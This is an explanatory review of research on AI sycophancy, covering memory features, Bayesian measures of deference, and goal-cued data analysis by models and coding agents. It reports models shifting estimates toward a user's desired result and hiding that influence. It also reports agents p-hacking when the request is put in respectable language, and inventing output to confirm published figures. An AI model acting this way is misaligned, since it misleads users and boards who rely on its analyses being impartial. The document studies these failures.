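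Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for such differences in ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. They invented one user with typical Republican views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, and another with typical Democratic views, without naming a party. ChatGPT learned these views either from its memory feature or from custom instructions, a text box where users describe themselves. A third user revealed nothing. The researchers then asked eight questions that weren't directly about those four issues.

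ChatGPT's answers to the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while its answers to the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Even when the answers covered the same subject, they differed in reasoning and vocabulary. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. Answers to the neutral user shared the most words with answers to the Democratic user who had custom instructions, which suggests that ChatGPT's default was closer to that user's outlook.

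This evidence is useful because it comes from a real product, but it can't show how large the effect is, because the study used one model and eight questions, and answers to the same question vary somewhat by chance. The researchers also had trouble getting ChatGPT to save the opinions. Repeating the statements ten times stored nothing, so they argued for the positions at length. After eight messages about abortion, ChatGPT saved a detailed note that included the user's support for using real-life cases to teach students about reproductive rights. It then saved the same user's views on diversity programs and gun control after a single sentence on each.

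### Newer tests of memory

Several benchmarks from 2026 test memory systems directly. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) uses synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then checks whether the model still answers the related question correctly. Across three memory systems and five models, the models were more sycophantic when they used a memory system than when they were given the earlier conversation itself. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation.

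This agrees with what Jain and colleagues found for three of their five models. The likely reason is that a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it. If the manager argued for a higher price in spring and the assistant replied that the survey was worrying, the full conversation would contain both points, but a profile might record only "wants higher prices". Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of someone else had little effect, which also suggests that a profile's content matters, not just its presence.

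A stored opinion can influence an answer long after the user has forgotten mentioning it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can tell when to rely on a memory and when to ignore, update or limit it. If the manager changed their mind in October, the assistant should stop using what they wanted in spring. If they ask what share of customers left after the last price rise, what they want should not affect the answer.

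*PersistBench* (2026) limits the term "memory-induced sycophancy" to questions whose answers should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. The model fails if stored beliefs or personal traits shift such an answer toward the user. This definition doesn't treat all personalization as a fault, but someone still has to decide which questions it covers.

### When is a shift excessive?

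A user's opinion can be evidence. The manager talks to customers every week and may know things that aren't in the sheet of figures, so a model that gave the manager's opinion no weight would be discarding information. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by how much support the claim had when the model answered, not by whether the claim turned out to be true. By that standard, a model can be sycophantic even when its answer is correct.

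Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to try to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. The rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. It requires estimates of the claim's probability before the evidence, and of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose the claim is that fewer than 9% of customers will leave at $55, and a model starts at 50%. The evidence is that only 3% left after the last rise. The model estimates a 60% chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

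> (.60 × .50) / (.60 × .50 + .30 × .50) = .30 / .45 = .67

The researchers also ask the model directly for its probability after the evidence. They do this with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the user's own opinion. The model's replies might look like this:

| Opinion in the prompt | Model's probability | Log-odds | Distance from .67 |
|---|---|---|---|
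| None | .70 | 0.85 | .03 |
| "Emma believes few will leave" | .75 | 1.10 | .08 |
| "I believe few will leave" | .80 | 1.39 | .13 |

BASIL measures how far an opinion moved the model by the shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's probability. The total shift here is 0.54, of which 0.25 appears for anybody's opinion and 0.29 only when the opinion is the user's. Atwell and colleagues treat the 0.29 as the user's extra influence. The last column shows whether the opinion moved the model closer to the Bayesian answer or further away.

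The study tested six models, most of them small, on predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral and judging whether behavior was acceptable in a given country. When models gave a single estimate, all six shifted significantly more toward the user's opinion than toward a third person's, but the size of this extra shift varied widely. It was equivalent to moving a 50% estimate to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the six. GPT-4o mini also shifted considerably toward the third person's opinion, so most of its total shift wasn't specific to the user.

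The user's opinion had little effect on the average distance from the Bayesian answer, changing it by no more than 0.06 in either direction, because larger effects canceled out. When a model had already gone too far toward a claim, a push from a user who believed the claim necessarily increased the error. If the model had instead reacted too little to the evidence, the same push often brought it closer to the Bayesian answer. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, since the model still hadn't used the evidence properly.

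One weakness of BASIL as a test of whether a shift is excessive is that its Bayesian answer uses only the evidence and gives the user's opinion no weight. Suppose the manager would back the rise 80% of the time if few customers were going to leave, and 60% of the time if many were. The manager's support is then weak evidence, and Bayes' rule raises the probability that few will leave from 67% to 73%. A model that answered 80% would still have overreacted, but by 7 points rather than 13.

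The comparison with a third person can either overstate or understate sycophancy. A stranger called Emma may know less than the manager, so some of the extra shift may be reasonable. But as Atwell and colleagues point out, a prompt that quotes only Emma may also imply that the user agrees with her, and the baseline would then include some sycophancy. The method works best for comparing models or showing that the source of an opinion matters. It can't establish exactly how much weight a particular user deserves.

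Models also appear to use some of the same weights to defer to users and to learn from good sources. Shapira and colleagues took the 1,000 weights that contributed most to deference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, out of billions, and set them to zero. The model deferred to users less and kept its general abilities, but it also accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources. A second small model gave similar results. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights contribute to flattery or to validating a user's moral views, so the rise in agreement that Jain and colleagues measured may have a different cause.

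### When reflecting the user is the purpose

Jain and colleagues cite proposals for assistants that users can align with their own values, and for models that answer a person's email in that person's writing style. An email assistant must give its owner's opinions more weight than other people's to be useful. A friend's advice is also valuable partly because the friend knows what matters to the person asking.

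Values can properly change a recommendation without changing the facts behind it. Suppose the manager would accept losing a tenth of the customers to get fewer support calls, while the colleague thinks the firm exists to build long relationships with small businesses. A good assistant could recommend $55 to the manager and $50 to the colleague. It should still tell both that the firm breaks even on revenue if about 9% of customers leave. Its estimate of how many will leave shouldn't depend on who is asking, unless that person has relevant information.

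This distinction helps with pricing but is less clear in ethics. In one of BASIL's tasks, the model estimates the probability that an action is moral, and a user's moral beliefs could count as evidence, as values to respect or as a mistake to challenge. The same difficulty affects ELEPHANT and Jain and colleagues' advice scenarios, where the forum's verdicts reflect what one online community thinks. An answer that sides with the user against the forum therefore isn't necessarily wrong. Klem and Peters acknowledge that warm or indirect answers can also be kind and appropriate.

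Jain and colleagues think an assistant can adapt to users without simply agreeing with them. In personal advice, it could take account of how users see themselves and still tell them what they did wrong. In politics, it could recognize a user's views and introduce others where appropriate. The researchers suggest that some mirroring of a user's perspective may help in personal advice but be out of place in a political discussion.

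Whether an answer should fit the user's opinions depends on the user's purpose as well as the topic. A voter who asks for one healthcare policy may want something worth campaigning for, in which case a policy that fits the voter's values would be a good answer. A student preparing for a debate could send the same request, but would be worse off with an explanation chosen to suit their existing views.

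## What happens to an analysis when the request hints at the desired result?

Users can see what a chatbot recommends when it gives advice, but they see less of what matters when it analyzes data, because the result depends on many earlier choices, such as which customers to count, what period to cover and what comparison to use. Each choice may have several reasonable options, which can lead to different conclusions.

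Suppose the manager gives an assistant the firm's customer records and asks how many customers left after the last price rise. The 3% in the sheet is 60 of 2,000 customers over three months. But 800 had annual contracts and couldn't leave yet, so the rate among the other 1,200 was 5%. Over a full year, 140 customers left, or 7%, though some of them would have left anyway. The assistant could truthfully report any of these figures, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know how much it depended on which customers and what period the assistant counted.

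Now suppose the manager adds, "I want to show the board that customers will accept $55." This is a goal cue, which hints at the result the user hopes for but adds no evidence. It differs from a stated belief because the manager can hope for a result without claiming it's true. The estimate shouldn't change, because the records are the same.

A single analysis can't show whether a hint about the desired result had an effect, because careful analysts disagree even without one. In a 2018 project, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts. Researchers who study these hints therefore have a model repeat the same analysis many times with each wording of the request and compare the results.

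### Hospital mergers with a known answer

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked fourteen models whether hospitals raise their prices after a merger. Allen and Peterson knew the true answer because they had generated the data themselves. The data cover 50 hospitals, 18 that merge and 32 that don't, with monthly prices for six departments over five years.

The usual method for such data is difference-in-differences. Prices tend to rise over time anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the merged hospitals would exaggerate the effect. The analyst therefore subtracts the change at the other hospitals:

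> effect = (merged after − merged before) − (others after − others before)

If prices rose by 12% at the merged hospitals and 9% at the others, the merger added about three percentage points. The method assumes that prices in both groups would have followed the same trend without the merger.

Allen and Peterson made the effect hard to estimate. The merger raised prices by 10% in maternity, 8% in cardiology and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in the other three departments. The increases built up over many months, and at the end of the five years they averaged about 8.3% in the three affected departments and 4.17% across all six. A correct but simpler analysis, which pools every department and every month after the merger, gives about 2%. All three figures describe the same data accurately, so an analyst can choose among them, but a finding of no effect would be wrong.

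In the neutral prompt, the user wanted to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. A second prompt began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and in a third, the user wanted to show that they don't. Allen and Peterson ran each prompt 30 times per model, or 15 times for the Gemini models. They then repeated all the runs with the hospitals relabeled as retail stores, for a total of 2,160 answers. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates without being told which model or prompt had produced them, and a human assistant who checked 46 answers got almost the same numbers.

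With the most accurate models, asking for an increase tended to raise the estimates, and asking for no increase pulled them toward zero. The drop was especially large for the recent leading models Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Allen and Peterson plot the size of each model's shift but don't list the values. The retail version produced the same overall pattern, so the models weren't just reacting to the subject of hospital prices.

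The prompts also affected the choice of method. Models were most likely to use fixed effects, a standard way to remove lasting differences between hospitals, when the prompt was neutral. Few models allowed for the gradual build-up of the price increases, and those that did were mostly leading models asked to show an increase. Allowing for the build-up is the better method here, but it produces a larger estimate. A reviewer who checked only whether each step was defensible would approve this one without seeing that the models seldom took it when the user wanted a different result.

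### Are abler models better at taking hints?

Allen and Peterson call a model's accuracy under the neutral prompt its intelligence, and the stability of its estimates its integrity. To score intelligence, they calculate how far the model's estimates for each department typically miss the true effect, and put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. To score integrity, they first measure how much the estimates shrink when the user wants to show no increase:

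> compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

Integrity is the negative of the average compliance across departments. If a model's estimates fall from 2% to 0.5%, its compliance is .75 and its integrity is −.75. Both scores are zero if the estimates don't change.

The models with the highest intelligence tended to have the lowest integrity, and newer models were on average more accurate but less stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities may explain both patterns. An analyst who knows many defensible methods has more chances to pick a convenient one. A more capable model may also be better at inferring what the user would like to hear, and preference training may reward it for acting on that. The opposing view is that ability protects against this influence, because a model that understands the data should recognize that the user's hopes are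 irrelevant and hold more firmly to its own conclusion.

These results suggest that ability alone doesn't protect a model, since four of the most capable models of the time shifted strongly. They are weaker evidence that ability makes the problem worse, partly because of how the scores work. Compliance is the shift divided by the neutral estimate, so a model that starts much too high looks stable. If its estimate falls from a wildly wrong 15% to 12%, it has moved twice as many percentage points as the model that went from 2% to 0.5%, but its integrity score is −.20 instead of −.75. Overestimating therefore lowers a model's intelligence score and raises its integrity score, which could by itself create some of the tradeoff between the two.

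The intelligence score is also flawed, because a model that always reported no effect would miss the true effect in each department by 4.17 points on average, the same as a model that correctly found the pooled effect of 1.8% and reported it for every department. Allen and Peterson also graded the answers from 0 to 9 on both method and results, which avoids these problems. The leading models' grades again fell the most under pressure, although they also started highest.

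Evidence from finance doesn't fit either view neatly. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about company filings, then added invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior that pointed away from the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | No details about the user | Details that conflict with the answer |
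|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 83% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 27% |

All eight models stayed between 80% and 85% accuracy when the added context was neutral, so the extra text alone can't explain the losses. Opus was initially the most accurate model and also kept the most accuracy. But GPT-5.2 lost about as much as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini 3 Pro lost more than any other model. In a harder test, where the models had to find the figures in the filings themselves, Opus lost no accuracy, while Kimi fell from 50% to 12%.

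A model that resisted one kind of pressure didn't necessarily resist another. When the user rejected the model's answer on the first set of questions and proposed a wrong one, GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 87%, while Opus's fell to 69%. A developer who tested only for open disagreement would have rated GPT-5.2 as highly reliable and missed its sensitivity to information about the user.

The models often didn't disclose the influence either. When the details appeared in the prompt, Opus didn't mention them in 58% of its wrong answers, and GPT-5.2 didn't in 76%. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway. The scoring also counts any departure from the reference answer as an error, even though a user who prefers a particular definition of profit may want a different number. A good analyst would then say which definition they had used.

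More capable models do seem better at resisting a plain false claim. In Celebi and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5 resisted such claims far better than a small Qwen model did. Capable models often know the one right answer to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended analysis has several defensible answers, and knowing more doesn't determine which one to report. This may be why ability protects models better in multiple-choice tests than in data analysis, but no study has tested this explanation directly.

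### When the user asks for harsh criticism

A user tired of flattery may ask a chatbot to be brutally critical, but Balani and Panda (2026) show in *Reporting Under Pressure* that this can also distort an analysis. They gave a model a summary of an experiment's results and asked for one of four things: a neutral account, a completely honest one, the harshest possible criticism, or a persistent search for anything meaningful or significant.

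The summary came in four versions:

- a real effect, large and consistent
- a confounded result, in which the length of the responses explained an apparent difference
- a large study that found no effect
- a study too small to tell whether there was an effect

The experiment produced 30 answers for each combination, 480 in total. A second model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each answer reached a wrong conclusion about the data. The table shows how often that happened.

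| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Harsh criticism | Search for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When the effect was real but the request demanded harsh criticism, the model argued that the difference might not be trustworthy, without denying that it appeared in the numbers. It gave reasons such as the sample size, that the effect was suspiciously similar across tasks, or that the same model had acted as a judge. These are reasonable concerns, but the model was wrong to treat them as grounds for doubting a result that the data strongly supported.

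Harsh criticism can't have had this effect everywhere, because skepticism is sometimes correct. Someone looking for reasons to dismiss a confounded result will find a good one. The summaries also showed that the confounded difference had failed a check for response length, so there was little left to interpret. This may help explain why none of the 120 answers about confounded data reached a wrong conclusion, even when the instruction was to search for significance.

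When the user's instruction favored a significant finding but the study was too small to tell whether there was an effect, the model usually mentioned the small sample and didn't report a positive finding. It instead called the result a credible null, meaning good evidence that there was no effect, which a study with 24 observations couldn't establish either. All 30 answers were therefore wrong, but not in the direction the instruction favored. This isn't mirroring, and it doesn't meet Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy, which requires the answer to shift toward the user's cue. The model may have overcorrected while resisting the instruction, but the experiment can't show that.

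The judge flagged only 5 of the 480 answers for making results look better than they were. Balani and Panda emphasize the 97% and 100% cells, but the 70% for harsh criticism of the small study also matters, because there, too, the accurate conclusion was that the evidence didn't settle the question.

### Changes in tone

The tone of an answer can also change while its conclusion stays correct. Balani and Panda had the judge mark answers whose language was more positive or negative than a neutral restatement. Harsh criticism changed the tone of 83% to 100% of the answers, depending on the data. On confounded results, 25 of 30 answers sounded more negative or defensive than necessary, although all 30 reached the right conclusion. The search for significance changed the tone of 90% of the answers about the large study with no effect, again with no wrong conclusions.

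The label for these changes, "tone only", is misleading in some cells. By definition it applies only when the conclusion is correct, but the judge also gave it to nearly all the answers it had marked wrong. The cells with correct conclusions are therefore the clearest evidence that tone can change on its own. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study used one model, which Balani and Panda don't name, and the judge was also a language model.

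A change of tone is less serious than a false conclusion, but it can still mislead. Suppose the firm's board reads that between 3% and 7% of customers left after the last price rise. In one version of the report this is "a manageable level of churn", and in another it is "a troubling loss that the data may understate". A fact-checker might pass both versions because the numbers match, but board members who remember the adjectives better than the numbers could vote differently depending on which version they read.

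### Hints, beliefs and orders

These results may not be about hints. Balani and Panda's harsh prompt told the model to focus only on weaknesses and not to look for positive interpretations. An answer that lists only weaknesses follows that instruction, and the user knows it will be one-sided. The analysis is poor when it concludes that a real effect is doubtful, which the prompt didn't ask for.

Allen and Peterson's prompts were closer to hints, though they also told the model to use the data "to show this effect". They argue that a helpful analyst could present the findings kindly, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing the estimate. A calculator that returned 5 for 2 + 2 because the user needed a 5 would be broken. This comparison works for the claim that prices didn't rise, which was false, but less well for a request to show an increase, because the data support 2%, 4.17%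 and 8.3%, and the user may reasonably want the largest figure. The analyst should then explain what that figure measures.

Two studies with many repeated analyses separate beliefs from instructions more clearly. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. A coding agent is a model that writes and runs its own programs and uses the results to decide what to do next. Seventy-three independent teams of human researchers had already analyzed the same data.

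Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second described the agent as a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and favors tougher immigration laws. The third instructed it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The table shows in how many analyses the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

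| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With only 20 runs, the small increases after a stated belief could easily be chance. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams. The agents changed some of their methods when given the belief, but didn't favor the choices that had shifted the human teams' results.

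Instructing Claude Code to select supporting results greatly changed its conclusions but had little effect on its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who checked only the statistics would have found little wrong, because the change was mostly in how Claude Code drew its conclusions from the estimates. Among the 73 human teams, too, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

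Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. An agent can commit in advance to a rule such as "the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six effects are negative and significant". Claude Code wrote such a rule in 11 of the 20 neutral plans but in only 8 of the 20 plans where it had to select supporting results. Missing rules can't fully explain the change, though. Only 12 of those 20 selective runs lacked a rule, yet 18 supported the hypothesis, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have supported it too, while none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. In one run, the agent adopted a new rule after seeing the results and counted how many effects pointed in the predicted direction.

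Codex hardly responded to the same instruction. Both agents ran on leading models, so this is another reason to doubt that a model's general ability determines how easily a user can steer it.

Bertran and colleagues also found that instructions affected results more than stated beliefs did, in about 5,000 analyses by four models using three datasets, including the soccer data. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Openly encouraging p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, made a much larger difference. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible.

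A separate model also audited every analysis for faults such as invented results. It rejected more than half of the analyses from the two prompts that asked for supporting evidence, compared with just over a fifth of the rest. But the wording of the prompt still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed. An auditor who examines one analysis at a time can find errors in it, but can't tell that a different request would have led to a different and equally defensible result.

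Neither of these studies tested what happens when a user states a belief. Alizadeh and colleagues assigned the belief to the agent, and Bertran and colleagues described the hypothesis itself as plausible or implausible. The weak effect of beliefs in these studies therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the multiple-choice tests, in which "I believe the answer is (B)" swayed many models. A manager who writes "I'm convinced customers will accept $55" may have more influence than either prompt did.

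### When agents refuse

Agents sometimes refuse to look for a desired result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described searching through many analyses as a way to report uncertainty, the agents did so and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater for studies whose design left more choices open.

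This result suggests that the agents were better at recognizing an improper request when it was stated openly than when it was put in respectable language. Simple obedience does not fully explain the result, since the agents rejected the clearest instruction and followed a more indirect one. A manager is unlikely to write "fake a low churn figure", but might write "explore reasonable definitions of churn and report the upper limit of what customers will tolerate", which sounds like good practice and sometimes is.

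*Inference after coding agents*, from November 2026, reports that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. A firm that sees an agent refuse on one dataset can't assume it will refuse on others.

When the hoped-for result is also the correct one, the effect of hinting at it can be hard to see. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts that encouraged agents to confirm published results. With these prompts, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% and Codex's from 62.1% to 74.1%. A push toward the published figure tends to raise accuracy whenever the data reproduce it, so these gains are less reassuring than they look. The effect was clearer when the analysis couldn't be completed. Under ordinary prompts, both agents correctly reported this. When encouraged to confirm the published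 result, they invented plausible output and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper, much as models fill in required fields for which they have no data.

Whether an agent was obeying or mirroring matters to the person who wrote the request. A manager who asks for the strongest defensible case for $55 knows that the analysis will leave things out, while one who only mentions hoping for $55 may believe the result is impartial. A board that sees the analysis without the prompt can't tell which request produced it, which is why Bertran and colleagues want analysts to disclose their prompts along with their code and data.

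## How do people respond to an assistant that matches their tone or shares their opinion?

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that users like a chatbot more when it talks as they do, although a shared way of speaking often creates rapport among people. Sharing a user's opinion has a much clearer effect. Users trust the chatbot more and become surer that they are right, even when there is good reason to think they aren't.

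### Matching the user's tone

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 American adults talk for ten minutes with a companion chatbot, designed for company rather than particular tasks. For about half of them, the chatbot had one fixed instruction, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". Before each reply to the others, software counted the pronouns, articles and other function words in the user's last five messages and turned the counts into a new instruction, for example to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

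People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the fixed one, and found it less personal and less humanlike. Rapport, trust and engagement did not differ significantly between the two. Participants even rated the fixed chatbot higher for adapting to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74.

The adaptive chatbot hardly mirrored users more than the fixed one did, so these results don't show that people dislike mirroring. Their average style matching didn't differ significantly, although the adaptive chatbot's held steady while the fixed chatbot slowly drifted away from the user's style. Brandt and Wang suspect that the changing instructions made the adaptive chatbot's manner vary between replies, so it seemed to lack a consistent personality, but they didn't test this. The evidence is also weak. Three of the seven ratings they compared differed significantly,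 but none of those differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies that were more favorable to matching. In one, a chatbot that adapted its language made a task feel less demanding. In others, matching made a chatbot seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate way of talking. In Brandt and Wang's own experiment, rapport depended on the chatbot's avatar instead. People who described an avatar in words and had an image model draw it reported more rapport (3.96) than people who picked a ready-made one (3.53). Neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no avatar, so even this benefit is uncertain.

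If abrupt changes of manner were the problem, a chatbot could match its user more gradually. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) tested several ways of doing this by replaying the 162 conversations in a simulation. For example, if the assistant's formality is 8 on a ten-point scale and the user writes at 2, an assistant that copies without limit drops to 2. One that can change by at most one point per turn drops to 7, and one that moves a quarter of the way toward the user each turn drops to 6.5. If the user's next message is formal again, the first assistant jumps back up, while the other two have barely moved.

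The simulation scored eight features of style, including informality, sentence length and sentiment. Combining a cap with gradual change raised the similarity between the chatbot's consecutive replies from .542 to .878, where 1 means an identical style. Similarity to the user fell by only 17%, though it fell more in three public collections of dialogue. The study shows that a designer can make a chatbot's style more consistent by giving up some matching. Nobody rated the simulated replies, so it does not show that users would like the result.

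Alternatively, the tone itself may matter more than whether it matches the user's. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 people a map and a chatbot that could direct them to an embassy. The chatbot was either warm and encouraging or curt, and neither version adapted to the user. With the friendly version, 76% of people found the embassy, compared with 62% with the curt one. Those who used the friendly version were also more satisfied with the conversation, by about six points on a scale from 19 to 133. Another 158 people had only written instructions, and they did best.

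Tone may not fully explain the friendly chatbot's advantage. The researchers told it to repeat its directions patiently when someone got confused, and told the curt one not to suggest any clarification. Both chatbots also gave some useful details only when asked, such as which of several churches was the right one, while the written instructions included them. Derner and colleagues think conversation added effort to a simple task, but people with the written instructions may just have had better information.

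None of these three studies tested whether matching a user's tone helps the user complete a task. The companion experiment had no task, and the navigation chatbots used the same tone with every user.

### Looking for a hidden rule

An assistant that agrees with a user's opinion can affect what the user learns. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with help from GPT-5.1. They adapted the task from an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960.

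Participants first saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last".

What a person with that guess saw next depended on their group:

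- In the confirming group, the chatbot chose a sequence that fitted both the guess and the real rule, such as 8-10-12.
- In the disconfirming group, it chose one that fitted the real rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14.
- In the random group, it took the next sequence from a list of random even numbers, such as 16-4-10, whatever the person had guessed.
- In the default group, it had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

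| Group | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as the default group, a highly significant difference and the clearest result. The default group also did worse than the disconfirming group, but that difference was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. The confirming group did not differ significantly from either the disconfirming or the default group.

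Random examples may have worked better than disconfirming ones because they ruled out more guesses at once. The sequence 2-8-14 shows that the numbers don't have to rise by two, but it still fits "even numbers in rising order". The sequence 16-4-10 rules out both guesses.

The differences in confidence were larger and more consistent. Confidence rose in the confirming and default groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly, and fell sharply in the disconfirming and random groups. Among people who never found the rule, confirming examples raised confidence by 10.5 points and disconfirming ones lowered it by 15.8. The large drop in the random group was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of its members still had the wrong rule. More people left that group before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group), but the difference in dropout can't explain a gap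 of more than 60 points between the two groups.

Batista and Griffiths argue that confirming examples would mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, someone gives "even numbers that rise by two" a 70% chance and "any even numbers" a 30% chance. Suppose also that if any even numbers are allowed, only one random example in ten would happen to rise by two. The chatbot shows 8-10-12, and Bayes' rule gives the narrow rule a new probability of

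> (.70 × 1) / (.70 × 1 + .30 × .10) = .70 / .73 = .96

A second example of the same kind raises it above 99%. This calculation is correct only if the chatbot chose its examples without regard to the guess. Someone who knew that the chatbot always picked examples to fit the guess would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and should stay at 70%.

The same analysis shows that a whole group of such people makes no progress. Imagine 100 people with these beliefs, of whom 70 name the narrow rule and 30 name the true one, and a chatbot that draws an example from whichever rule each person names. The 70 become 96% sure of the narrow rule. Of the 30, three happen to get a sequence that rises by two and also become 96% sure of the narrow rule, while the other 27 see that it must be wrong. The average belief in the narrow rule is 73 × .96 / 100, or 70%, exactly what it was before. Batista and Griffiths prove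 this for any set of possible rules, provided that people name rules in proportion to how likely they think them:

> average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here, h is a possible rule, d₀ is the first sequence, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. Individuals become more certain, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

The chatbot could have this effect without flattering anyone or stating anything false, since 8-10-12 does fit the hidden rule. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but didn't tell it how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8% of people found the rule, twice the default rate, although the researchers don't report whether the difference was significant. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise in this task.

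The default result is harder to interpret. Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm users' guesses. But when comparing discovery rates, they counted any gap of up to 11.9 percentage points as negligible, which is twice the default group's entire rate. The confidence ratings support the conclusion better. However, GPT-5.1 may have continued the obvious pattern after 2-4-6 for everyone, whatever they guessed, which would mislead people in the same way but would not be mirroring. The task was also abstract and had no real stakes.

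The manager who wants to charge $55 could run into the same problem by asking for examples of similar price rises. If the assistant picks three firms that raised prices and kept their customers, the manager would be wrong to treat them as three independent pieces of evidence, even if all three cases are real.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Most questions about personal conflicts can't be checked against a known answer, so it is harder to tell whether agreement has misled someone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, then tested how an endorsement affects people.

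The paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. News reports repeated the figure, including Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, which has models "49 percent more likely" to affirm a person's view. But the 49 is a difference in percentage points. It appears to be the average of three results:

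| Material | Humans endorsed | Models endorsed, on average | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 |
| 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | No human comparison | 47% | 47 |

On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as the human advisers did. The usual description of a 49% increase understates this gap, because an increase of 49% over the human rate would bring the models only to 58%. On the forum posts, a percentage increase can't be calculated because the human rate was zero by design.

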